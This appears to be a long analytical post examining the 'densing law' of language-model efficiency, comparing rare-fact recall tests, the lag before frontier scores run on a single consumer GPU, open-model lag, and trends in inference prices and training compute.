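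Refusals could hide real progress. Llama 3.1 8B scores 39.2%, nearly five points less than Llama 3 8B, which came out three months earlier. The share of fourth-tier questions that the model declined to answer rose from about 30% to about 60%, so the lower score may reflect more refusals rather than less knowledge. If newer models refuse more often, a score that treats refusals as errors will underestimate their factual recall. However, the first version of Li's paper took off a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, which favours models that refuse rather than guess. With that scoring, the date coefficient was −0.0010 a month, again not clearly different from zero.

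Li also ran the regression on scores that developers had published for other tests.

| Test | Open models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| Li's test | 93 | 0.09 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

The less a test depends on rare facts, the faster scores rise. Contamination and practice may contribute to the gains in the lower rows, since developers have a strong incentive to do well on GPQA Diamond, and long reasoning certainly contributes. Doubling a model's size adds roughly 8 points on MMLU-Pro, so the rate at which scores rise on that test implies that density doubles about every ten months. That is close to the eight months estimated from the best 13B models, but much slower than the densing law's rate.

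### The replication

The two LessWrong authors who doubted the statistics behind the densing law reran Li's analysis in 2026, soon after its first version appeared. They found two serious problems.

About 9% of the questions (131 of 1,400) were flawed. Most of these asked about a researcher who shares a name with another researcher, a problem that affected a quarter of the questions about researchers. Others had no settled answer. For example, Oxford's founding year depends on the definition, because teaching began there long before the university received its charter.

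The other problem was that Li's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it didn't. Each wrong answer loses a point, so a model that guesses a lot can score below zero in the hard tiers. Raising those scores to zero mostly helped small models, which narrowed the gap between small and large ones. A given rise in score then seemed to require a much larger rise in size, which inflated the size estimates for the best closed models.

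Li had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. After fixing both problems, the two authors got about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% band from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, but they don't trust that number either. Li accepted the criticism, said software agents had produced the paper and code in about four days, and agreed that the method couldn't reliably size closed models. The July revision removes the penalty and 89 flawed questions, and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion. The estimate for GPT-4o fell from 720 billion to about 390 billion between the two versions, so the estimate is weak evidence of that model's size.

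The time trend stayed flat when the fit allowed each of 22 developers its own average level, and when it did the same for each of 33 model families. It also stayed flat when the fit left out the reasoning versions, then the open models that define the tiers, and both with and without the scoring error. In all these checks, the date coefficient was within 0.004 a month of zero, compared with about 0.012 if the densing law held.

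The two authors disagree with Li about what this means. Li calls the result a falsification of the densing law, but accepts that the law holds for reasoning and similar skills. They conclude only that recall of rare facts hasn't improved in models of a given size, which the densing law wasn't meant to cover. They point out that such models have improved a lot on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval.

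Their reading fits the evidence better, because the law is based mainly on tests of reasoning, mathematics and programming, and even MMLU mostly tests textbook knowledge. A user who needs a model to write code can ignore Li's result, but someone who wants a small model to answer questions from memory about local history or minor companies shouldn't expect the law to apply.

### Bits per parameter

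In theory, the amount of information in each fact limits recall. If a town could have been founded in any year since 1500, recording the year takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512. A better training method can't reduce this by much, since nothing else the model has learned reveals the year.

Researchers have trained transformers on invented data to measure how many such bits they can hold. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits per parameter for models trained on made-up facts. At that rate, a 7B model could hold 14 billion bits, which by the paper's estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models trained on random data.

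These limits are too high to explain the flat trend by themselves. At 2 bits per parameter, an 8B model has room for about 1.8 billion founding years. Yet the 8B models in Li's results get at most 12% of the fifth-tier questions right. These models also have to store much else, including the names of the towns, but they probably have room for the founding year of Eliot, Maine.

How often a fact appears in the training text probably matters more. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies when each fact appears 1,000 times during training, and it falls to 1 bit at 100 times. The founding year of a small town may appear on only a few web pages. Developers could repeat such pages more often to improve recall, but few have a commercial reason to. Recall at a fixed model size might therefore still improve if they did, until the model reached its storage limit.

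Li's own argument supports the same conclusion. He divides a model's parameters into those that hold facts, those that handle procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. If better methods shrink the last two groups, a model of the same size has more room for facts, and its recall should slowly rise. Recall has risen barely or not at all, which suggests that developers use the extra room for something else.

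Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) appear to challenge the storage limit in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They trained small transformers on 45 to 49,920 random facts and searched for the narrowest model that could learn them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They trained for up to 40,000 passes over the data and tuned the training settings carefully, and they think earlier studies found a linear relation because those studies did neither.

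Basareh and colleagues leave the embedding table out of their parameter count, but the table gets longer as the number of facts grows. A one-layer model of width 32 has about 12,800 parameters outside the table, which can hold at most 410,000 bits at 32 bits each. Recording 50,000 random facts with 1,000 possible answers each takes about 500,000 bits. Much of the information must therefore be in the table, and total parameters still have to grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues may well be right that 2 bits per parameter is too low, but their result doesn't remove the limit.

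Total parameters predict recall better than active ones because a mixture-of-experts model can store a fact in any expert, and the router only has to send the right token there. *Physics of Language Models* found that a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much as a model with 32 experts and the same total parameters, even though the latter used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token. By that ratio, a mixture-of-experts model with 30B total parameters would hold about as many facts as a dense 23B model.

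Among the mixture-of-experts models in Li's results, total parameters account for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the active counts mostly fall in a narrow range and so can't explain much variation. In the first version of the data, predictions of a model's size were typically off by a factor of 1.5 with total parameters and 1.7 with active ones. But if the regression uses active parameters, the shift to sparser models makes recall appear to improve by 0.84 points a month, about two thirds of the densing law's prediction.

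Quantisation can also make a model lose facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. An 8B model would then hold 5.6 billion bits of knowledge instead of 16 billion. A 16B model at 4 bits takes up the same memory as an 8B model at 8 bits, but by these figures it would hold 30% fewer facts. Real models may lose less, because the ones in the experiment already held as much knowledge as they could.

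### Letting the model search

A small model doesn't have to remember everything if it can look things up. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the best passages into the prompt. Li cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that retrieval succeeds on less popular facts that models fail to recall.

Retrieving facts instead of memorizing them could save many parameters. Qwen3.5-9B scores 18 points less than GPT-3.5 on Li's test, and at 16 points per tenfold increase in size, closing that gap from memory would take about 14 times as many parameters. *Physics of Language Models* counts 20.5 billion words in Wikipedia and textbooks combined, or roughly 120 GB, which fits on a laptop's disk. Only the retrieved passages need working memory, and 2,000 extra tokens take about 0.13 GB for the ternary 27B model.

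Search works best for questions like Li's, which contain the right search terms. It helps less when the model has to notice that a fact is relevant. A doctor who has never heard of a rare disease won't look it up, and a small model has the same problem. The model also has to detect wrong or outdated pages, and searching takes time and usually an internet connection.

Retrieval also changes what a comparison measures. A 4B model with a search engine may well answer more factual questions than a 70B model without one, but we would learn little from this about what the 4B model can do with its parameters alone. Giving both models the same search engine would be fairer. The larger model would then lose much of its advantage in recall, and the result would depend more on reading and reasoning, where small models have improved most.

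## Measuring how soon frontier scores run on one consumer GPU

Someone with a gaming PC may care more about how soon a model as good as today's best will run on their own graphics card, or GPU, than about how fast parameter counts fall. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that this takes 6 to 12 months.

### What fits on the card

Somala and Emberson require the whole model to fit in the card's memory, next to everything else it needs while running:

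memory = weights + cache + overhead

The weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter, because "4-bit" files usually average slightly more than 4 bits. The cache holds intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them, and takes 6.6 GiB for 8,000 tokens. Another 2 GiB goes to the software that runs the card. (A GiB is 2^30 bytes, about 7% more than a GB.)

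| | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised memory | 24 GB | 32 GB |
| Converted to GiB | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| Left after cache and overhead | 13.8 GiB | 21.2 GiB |
| The same in bytes | 14.8 billion | 22.8 billion |
| Divided by 0.54 bytes | 27B parameters | 42B parameters |
| Limit in the study | 28B | 40B |

The rounding doesn't change which models qualify, since no model in the data falls between the calculated limits and the study's. Manufacturers normally quote graphics memory in binary units already. In that case, the conversion to GiB is unnecessary and the limits would be about 31B and 46B.

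The size of the cache matters more. Somala and Emberson allow almost 0.9 GB per thousand tokens, while PrismML's figures for its ternary 27B model work out to 0.07 GB. With the smaller cache, the same arithmetic gives a maximum model size of about 40B parameters on the RTX 4090 and 54B on the RTX 5090, so the older card could have run the 32B models that Somala and Emberson assign only to the newer one.

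Long reasoning leaves less memory for the model itself. Somala and Emberson note that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer, which would raise their cache estimate to 15 GiB. The RTX 5090 would then have room for only about 25B parameters, and many of the best models in the study would no longer fit. The problem is less serious for models designed to use a small cache, which can reason for a long time without running out of memory.

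The budget also puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage, because they usually perform worse than a dense model of the same total size. A user can fit a larger model by keeping some of the experts in main memory or by compressing the model further. For example, an RTX 5090 would hold about 86B parameters at the 0.26 bytes per parameter of PrismML's ternary file. Somala and Emberson expect these methods to shorten the lag only modestly, because they make the model slower or worse.

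### Two trend lines

To find the best small models of each period, Somala and Emberson searched results from Artificial Analysis and the public leaderboard that Puri used. They preferred scores from Artificial Analysis, then from Epoch AI's own tests, then from developers, whose scores tend to be slightly higher. Some good models are missing because nobody had published suitable scores for them.

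They then fitted one straight line to the record scores of single-card models over time and another to the records of all models. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | Average lag |
| --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | 12.4 months |

The index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the top three rows aren't independent. On LMArena, people instead compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, and the site turns their votes into a rating like the ones in chess.

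The longer lag on LMArena may mean that developers tune small models more for well-known benchmarks than for general usefulness. Somala and Emberson say this is one reason the lag may be longer in everyday use than on benchmarks. But LMArena voters also reward style, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of ability too.

Single-card models gained 125 rating points a year on LMArena, compared with 80 at the frontier. At those rates, gaining 100 points takes the frontier 15 months and single-card models less than 10, so the lag shrinks by over 5 months for every 100 points. Single-card models took 16 months to match GPT-4 Preview's rating from November 2023, but only 9 to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from October 2024. The average of 12.4 months therefore probably overstates the lag at the end of the period. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the best single-card model would eventually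 have to outscore the best model of any size.

The lag on GPQA Diamond also varies a lot. The next table shows how many months passed between each frontier record and the first single-card model that matched it, calculated from the study's scores.

| Frontier model | Score | First single-card match | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 31% | Phi-3 Medium, April 2024 | 10.3 months |
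| Claude 2, July 2023 | 35% | Gemma 2 27B, June 2024 | 11.5 months |
| GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 | 42% | Phi-4, December 2024 | 13.2 months |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 47% | Phi-4, December 2024 | 9.4 months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 49% | Phi-4, December 2024 | 7.0 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 54% | Phi-4, December 2024 | 5.7 months |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 62% | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, January 2025 | 4.3 months |
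| o1, December 2024 | 75% | None by August 2025 | Over 8 months |

Half of these waits ended on the same day, with Phi-4. Qwen2.5-32B had reached 47% three months earlier, but it exceeded the 28B-parameter limit for the RTX 4090. Counting it would shorten the waits for GPT-4 Preview and Claude 3 Opus by almost three months each.

The lag also depends on the direction of counting. Phi-4 scored 57.5% only 3 months after o1-mini, the first frontier model to score at least that much. Counting forward from the frontier models that Phi-4 matched gives a lag of 6 to 13 months instead. Trend lines are useful because they average over these jumps, but an average lag of 7.4 months is a poor guide to how long any particular score will take.

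### From a lag to a halving time

Let F be the size of the frontier model and C the size of the single-card model that matches it. The parameter count has halved log2(F/C) times during the lag, so

halving time = lag / log2(F/C)

For a lag of 7 months and a 40B model, the halving time is 3.5 months if the frontier model had 160B parameters, 2.1 months if it had 400B, and 1.3 months if it had 1.8 trillion, like the original GPT-4. The densing law's 3.5 months is compatible with lags of 6 to 12 months if the frontier models had between about 130B and 430B parameters. Those sizes are plausible, but this is a weak test of the densing law, since almost any halving time fits some guess about the size of closed models.

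C should be the size of the model that matched the score, not the largest size the card can hold. Phi-4 has 15B parameters and used only part of an RTX 4090's memory. The table applies the formula to GPT-4o, whose size outsiders have estimated.

| Test | First single-card match | Lag | If GPT-4o has 111B | If 200B | If 400B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 (15B) | 7.0 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months | 1.5 months |
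| MMLU-Pro | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (15B) | 8.3 months | 2.9 months | 2.2 months | 1.8 months |
| LMArena | Gemma 3 27B | 10.0 months | 4.9 months | 3.4 months | 2.6 months |

Most of these halving times are shorter than the densing law's. They are probably too short, because they are calculated as if no model smaller than GPT-4o had reached its scores by May 2024, and because each period ends on the day of a new record. The MMLU-Pro row also compares a reasoning model with one that answers directly. Over the 23 months from GPT-4o to Gemma 4 E4B, a similar calculation gave a halving time of 4 to 6 months, though on a different test.

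Comparing two open models avoids guessing model sizes. In May 2026, Epoch AI published scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is small enough for an RTX 5090, scored 144.9 in February 2026. Qwen3-235B-A22B had scored 145.8 seven months earlier. The newer model has 6.7 times fewer total parameters, so the count halved every 2.6 months, or every 2.5 months if only active parameters are counted.

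This is fast even compared with the densing law, and both models come from the same developer. But each score has an uncertainty range of more than ten points, and Qwen3-235B may not have been the smallest model at that level in July 2025. If a model half its size had already scored 144.9, the halving time would be 4.0 months.

The halving time can also change while the lag stays steady. If the lag to a 40B model stays at 7 months while frontier models grow from 160B to 320B, the halving time falls from 3.5 months to 2.3. If frontier models instead shrink, as Erdil thinks they did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the same lag implies slower progress.

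### Better cards and better models

NVIDIA released the RTX 4090 in October 2022 and the RTX 5090 in January 2025, so the size limit for models on one consumer GPU rose by about half a doubling in 27 months. At one halving every 3.5 months, better models reduce the number of parameters needed for the same performance by that factor in less than two months.

The scores in the August 2025 study lead to a similar result. On MMLU-Pro, the best model under 28B had reached 77%, and the best under 40B had reached 82%. Frontier models first reached those scores about six weeks apart, in October and December 2024, so the new card shortened the lag by that much. On GPQA Diamond, the card did not shorten the lag measured back from the best scores, because o1 was the first frontier model to pass both the best 28B-class score (68.9%) and the best 40B-class score (74%).

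Xiao and colleagues combine progress in models and hardware in a different way. They cite an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, or 767 days, and multiply this growth by the growth in density. When two quantities grow exponentially, their growth rates add, so the doubling time T of the product is given by

1/T = 1/99 + 1/767

With the 99-day estimate for density from the paper's summary, this gives T = 88 days, the figure in their paper. The 95-day estimate in the main text would give 85 days, and the later estimate of 3.5 months would give about 93. They conclude that the effective size of the largest model that can run on a chip of a given price doubles every 88 days, or grows 18-fold in a year. The growth in density alone would give a 13-fold increase.

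But computing power affects how fast a model runs, while whether it fits depends on memory, which has improved much more slowly on gaming cards. The RTX 4090 launched at $1,599 with 24 GB and the RTX 5090 at $1,999 with 32 GB, so memory per dollar rose by 7%. Even ignoring price and using the rise from 28B to 40B parameters, the combined doubling time is 93 days instead of 88. Density accounts for almost all of the growth in either calculation, so any error in the densing law carries over to the combined figure.

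Gaming cards may, however, understate how fast the memory of local hardware has grown. Some newer computers share one large pool of memory between the processor and the graphics chip. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) includes these machines and reports that the memory of local hardware grew about 126-fold from 2012 to 2025. It doubled every 1.9 years, slightly faster than computing power per dollar. Someone who buys such a machine can run models with far more than 40B parameters, but any lag measured on it is hard to compare with one measured on a gaming card.

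### The lag of open models of any size

Models that run on one consumer GPU are a subset of open-weight models, so on the same measure they can't be closer to the frontier than the best open model. Their lag is therefore the time it takes any open model to match a frontier score, plus the extra time it takes to match it with a model small enough for one GPU.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models, with no limit on size, were an average of 3.5 months behind the best closed models on its index, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap had sometimes closed. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

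In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Both studies count a statistical tie as catching up. In the later one, an open model has caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the data. This rule is generous, and the lag rises to six months if the open model's score has to be strictly higher.

Raschka (2026) gives the newest estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which stays on one scale over time, and counted the days back from each open release to the first closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November 2026. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was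 177 days behind.

The difference between 64 and 93 days comes only from the passage of time, which also explains much of the disagreement between estimates. The lag grows by a day every day between releases, so a chart that shows only release days makes open models look better than a daily average does. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks record-setting open models on their release days, lists lags from 2.2 to 9.8 months, the longest being for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024.

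The lag also depends on the skill tested. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag for cybersecurity in October 2026. Epoch AI also found open models about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months for the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from METR, which tests AI agents on work of known duration.

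| Measure | Period | Lag of the best open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the strict rule) |
| Task length (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Progress Index (Raschka) | 3 December 2026 | 3.1 months |

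These figures don't show a clear trend, given the differences in method. They leave out unreleased models, so the lag behind the best model in existence is longer. Open models also do worse on private tests, where Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* put them 8 to 10 months behind.

### Single-card models in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated Somala and Emberson's study for 2026, but scores for a few models give a rough idea of the lag. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the hosted version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025). It came out ten months after o3, so by the strict rule it was at least ten months behind. This estimate is very uncertain, because the top of the model's score range is above GPT-5, which came out less than seven months before it. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B, released in April 2026, may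 soon have replaced it as the best single-card model, but Gemma has no score in Epoch AI's table.

Much smaller models weren't far behind. Qwen reports 76.2% on GPQA Diamond and 79.1% on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3.5-4B, which has a tenth of the parameters that fit on an RTX 5090. In the table from Somala and Emberson's study, frontier models first reached those scores in January 2025 and December 2024, so the 4B model was 13 to 15 months behind in March 2026. (If Qwen's GPQA score is too high, the real lag on that test is longer.)

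The best result for a single card came in August 2026, when Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, one point below the 753B GLM-5.2. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released in March. If those two models were still level on the August version of the index, the 27B model was five and a half months or slightly more behind the frontier. Somala and Emberson found a similar lag of 6.3 months on the 2025 version.

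A model that fits in a GPU's memory can still run poorly. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reports severe bottlenecks in the software that runs the model, which plenty of memory on the card can't fix.

The score of 52 may also overstate the model's ability. Since October 2026, tests with private questions or answers have made up 60% of the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). With the new version, the gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. Other changes to the index may explain some of the widening, but its direction agrees with Ihle's results. Claude Opus 5.5 now has the top score, 58, and the best open model has 46. A 27B model would probably score lower still, and its lag on the new version is likely longer than five and a half months.

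### Everyday questions

A person may not need a frontier model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave about a million standalone questions to models that can run on local machines. Half were real messages to ChatGPT, nearly half were reasoning problems, and the rest came from MMLU-Pro and a graduate-level test. An answer to a chat message passed if another model rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B. Answers to the other questions had to be correct.

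| Year | Best local model | Total parameters | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | 47B | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 71.3% |

The study limits active parameters to 20B but not total parameters. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b, which is far too large for an RTX 5090, on an Apple computer with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-14B, which fits easily, succeeded on 60.0% of the questions. On a gaming card, the improvement from 2024 to 2025 may therefore have been only about half as large as the table suggests. The low figure for 2023 is also doubtful, because the paper gives the name of Mixtral's base version, and base models are bad at answering chat messages.

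Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that local models can handle 88.7% of the questions, but only if someone picks the best of more than 20 models for each question, which no user can do without knowing the right answer in advance. A more useful result is that the best single model succeeded on 88.9% of chat messages but only 64.9% of the reasoning problems, so a person who mostly wants help with writing or practical advice has less reason to wait for a better model.

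These results also allow a small check on the halving time. Qwen3-4B, from April 2025, succeeded on 49.6% of the questions, slightly more than Llama-3.1-8B from July 2024. On this mix of questions, the parameter count needed for the same success rate halved in about nine months.

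## Comparing the parameter rate with falling prices and training compute

Newer language models can reach the same score with fewer parameters, at a lower price to use, or with less training compute. One of these can fall while another rises, but people often quote the three rates as if they were the same, partly because each can be around tenfold a year.

For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B, scores higher than the older model when it reasons at length. Training compute can be calculated from the active parameters and the amount of training text, which was 18 trillion tokens for the older model and 36 trillion for the newer one. The running costs are estimates from a late-2025 LessWrong post.

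| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 72B | 30B | 2.4-fold fall |
| Active parameters | 72B | 3B | 24-fold fall |
| Training compute (operations) | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.5 × 10²³ | 12-fold fall |
| Cost of running the Intelligence Index | about $3.40 | about $38 | 11-fold rise |

The newer model uses far less arithmetic per token, but it cost more to run because it generates about seven times as many tokens and hosting companies charged more for each one.

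### What goes into a price

The price of running a benchmark is roughly

tokens × operations per token × cost per operation × markup

Model size affects only the second factor, through the active parameters. The cost per operation depends on chips, electricity and how busy the provider keeps its machines. The markup can be below 1 if a company sells at a loss to win customers.

Xiao and colleagues treat falling prices as a consequence of the densing law. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022. By August 2024, the cheapest model that outperformed it, Gemini 1.5 Flash, cost $0.075. The price fell 267-fold in 20 months, halving about every 2.5 months (they give 2.6). They note that the price fell faster than density grew, and attribute the difference to better software for running models.

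The halving time also depends on which two prices are compared. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 at $2 per million tokens, so the first tenfold fall took three months and came from the same company. Starting from that price gives a halving time of 3.6 months. The $0.075 is Google's price for input only, and output cost $0.30. Under the common assumption of three input tokens for every output token, the average is $0.13 and the halving time since March 2023 is 4.3 months.

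Another pair of models shows how much of a price decline can come from things other than size. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports that the cost of matching the June 2023 GPT-4 on WeirdML fell about 430-fold, from about $0.60 to $0.0014 with Llama 3.3 70B. If GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, the parameter count fell only 26-fold. The remaining factor of 17 has to come from cheaper hardware, better serving software, lower margins or shorter answers. That factor is probably an underestimate, because GPT-4 didn't use all its parameters for each token and the Llama model does.

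### Competition, hardware and algorithms

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They collected the lowest available token prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. They then fitted

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

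Here logit(score) is the log-odds of a correct answer and t is time in years. At a fixed score, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year. The main results exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table gives the yearly fall in cost with its 90% interval.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, after removing hardware gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
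| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3-fold (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | – | – |

The paper summarises the first column as 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The result for software bugs is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no decline.

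The open-weight column is meant to remove the effect of competition. Anyone can host an open model, so Gundlach and colleagues expect its price to stay close to the cost of the chips. If closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, the difference is probably due to shrinking profits. Dividing the first column by the second gives a competition effect of about 1.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.5-fold on mathematics. For hardware, they use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, a factor of 1.4. That leaves about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to algorithms.

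"Algorithms" here means everything left over, including better training data, distillation, mixture-of-experts designs, and probably better serving software and lower precision. It would also include any change in the margins of the companies that host open models. The 3-fold figure depends on looking only at the most cost-effective models. With all 72 open-weight data points for GPQA Diamond, the yearly fall is 1.2-fold, and after the hardware adjustment the cost rises slightly. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers optimise for something other than cheap benchmark scores, such as speed.

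A 3-fold gain from algorithms is compatible with the densing law's 11-fold fall in parameters if the number of tokens per answer grew about 3.4-fold a year, since 11 / 3.4 is 3.2. That growth is plausible because reasoning models became common in this period, but Gundlach and colleagues didn't estimate it. The law also covers base models and total parameters, while prices are for tuned models and depend mostly on active parameters.

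### Price per token and price per answer

The price per token was a reasonable guide to the cost of an answer until reasoning models appeared. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Zou (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price is 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total cost was 38% higher. If both models were billed for a similar mix of tokens, Gemini must have used about seven times as many (1.38 / 0.2 = 6.9).

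The cost is also hard to predict. When Zou ran the same question repeatedly, the number of thinking tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. A benchmark run averages over many questions, so this variation matters less for trends than for someone budgeting for a few expensive tasks.

A fixed score can get cheaper to reach while the best available score gets more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on each benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among the cost-effective models, but by only 0.68 at a fixed cost. About half of the apparent progress was therefore associated with higher spending. *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from Epoch AI, argues that the high cost of running the best models may not last, because the cost of reaching any given level of performance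 soon falls.

### Why price estimates range from 1.7-fold to 900-fold

Epoch AI's earlier study found that prices per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year between April 2023 and March 2025, depending on the benchmark and score. Gundlach and colleagues say their estimates are lower because they count the extra tokens that newer models generate, their data start a year later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

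A later Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), also counts tokens. It reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from $0.30 per question in January 2025 to $0.0004 less than 18 months later. Roodman and Bye calculate this as a 725-fold fall, which is a halving about every 1.9 months.

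That example is extreme partly because it starts when the score was new. Costs fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar difference between score levels on GPQA Diamond, where costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest group and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The rate at which prices fall is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long models had been able to reach the score when the measurement began.

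One reader objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investor subsidies explain some of the price decline. The concern is fair for closed models but weaker for open models hosted by many competing companies. Another reader pointed out that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, which probably get cheaper much more slowly than benchmark answers.

Economists use a different method, the hedonic index, which gives much lower rates. It relates the prices of all models on sale to their capability, then measures how the price of the same capability changes over time. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applied it to prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026 and found a fall of about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with an interval from 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold. Nearly all other studies follow only the cheapest model at each capability level, so they miss the many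 models whose prices barely fall. Half of the decline came in two months, when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data, and the index didn't fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu's data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but they can't test Epoch AI's trend because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set it.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also uses a hedonic index and finds that prices fell 71% a year, or 3.4-fold. Its index starts in February 2024, gives more weight to models that people use more, and adjusts for speed and context length, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In both studies, nearly all the decline comes from new models, because companies rarely cut the price of an old one.

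One of Zhu's checks is also relevant to capability density. Leaving out six tests with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the distances between them, which density also depends on. In two of three versions of the calculation, leaving out these tests slowed the price decline by 0.40 to 0.51 a year on a log scale, when the main estimate of the decline is only 0.51.

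### Training compute

Estimates of training compute measure two different things. The first is the rate of catching up, or how much less compute a developer needs today to match an existing model. The second is how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match today's best models. Researchers have to extrapolate this second figure because nobody trained those larger models with the old methods.

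Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on a single scale of capability and then assumed

C = k · ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute and b the quality of its training methods. Models from one family share nearly the same methods, so comparing large and small members gives k. The growth of b over time then shows how much extra compute the better methods are worth, which comes to about sixfold a year. The weak point is k, which rests on 12 models from three generations of Llama. Ho and colleagues also measured catching up directly, as a check. The results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year with a median of about 10-fold, and they considered that method unreliable.

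The LessWrong post with the Qwen estimates mainly uses the direct method. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, its author found the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line through them. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025. The training compute needed for a given score fell nearly 60-fold a year by a weighted average of the lines, and 16-fold by the median. The author chose the weights by judgement.

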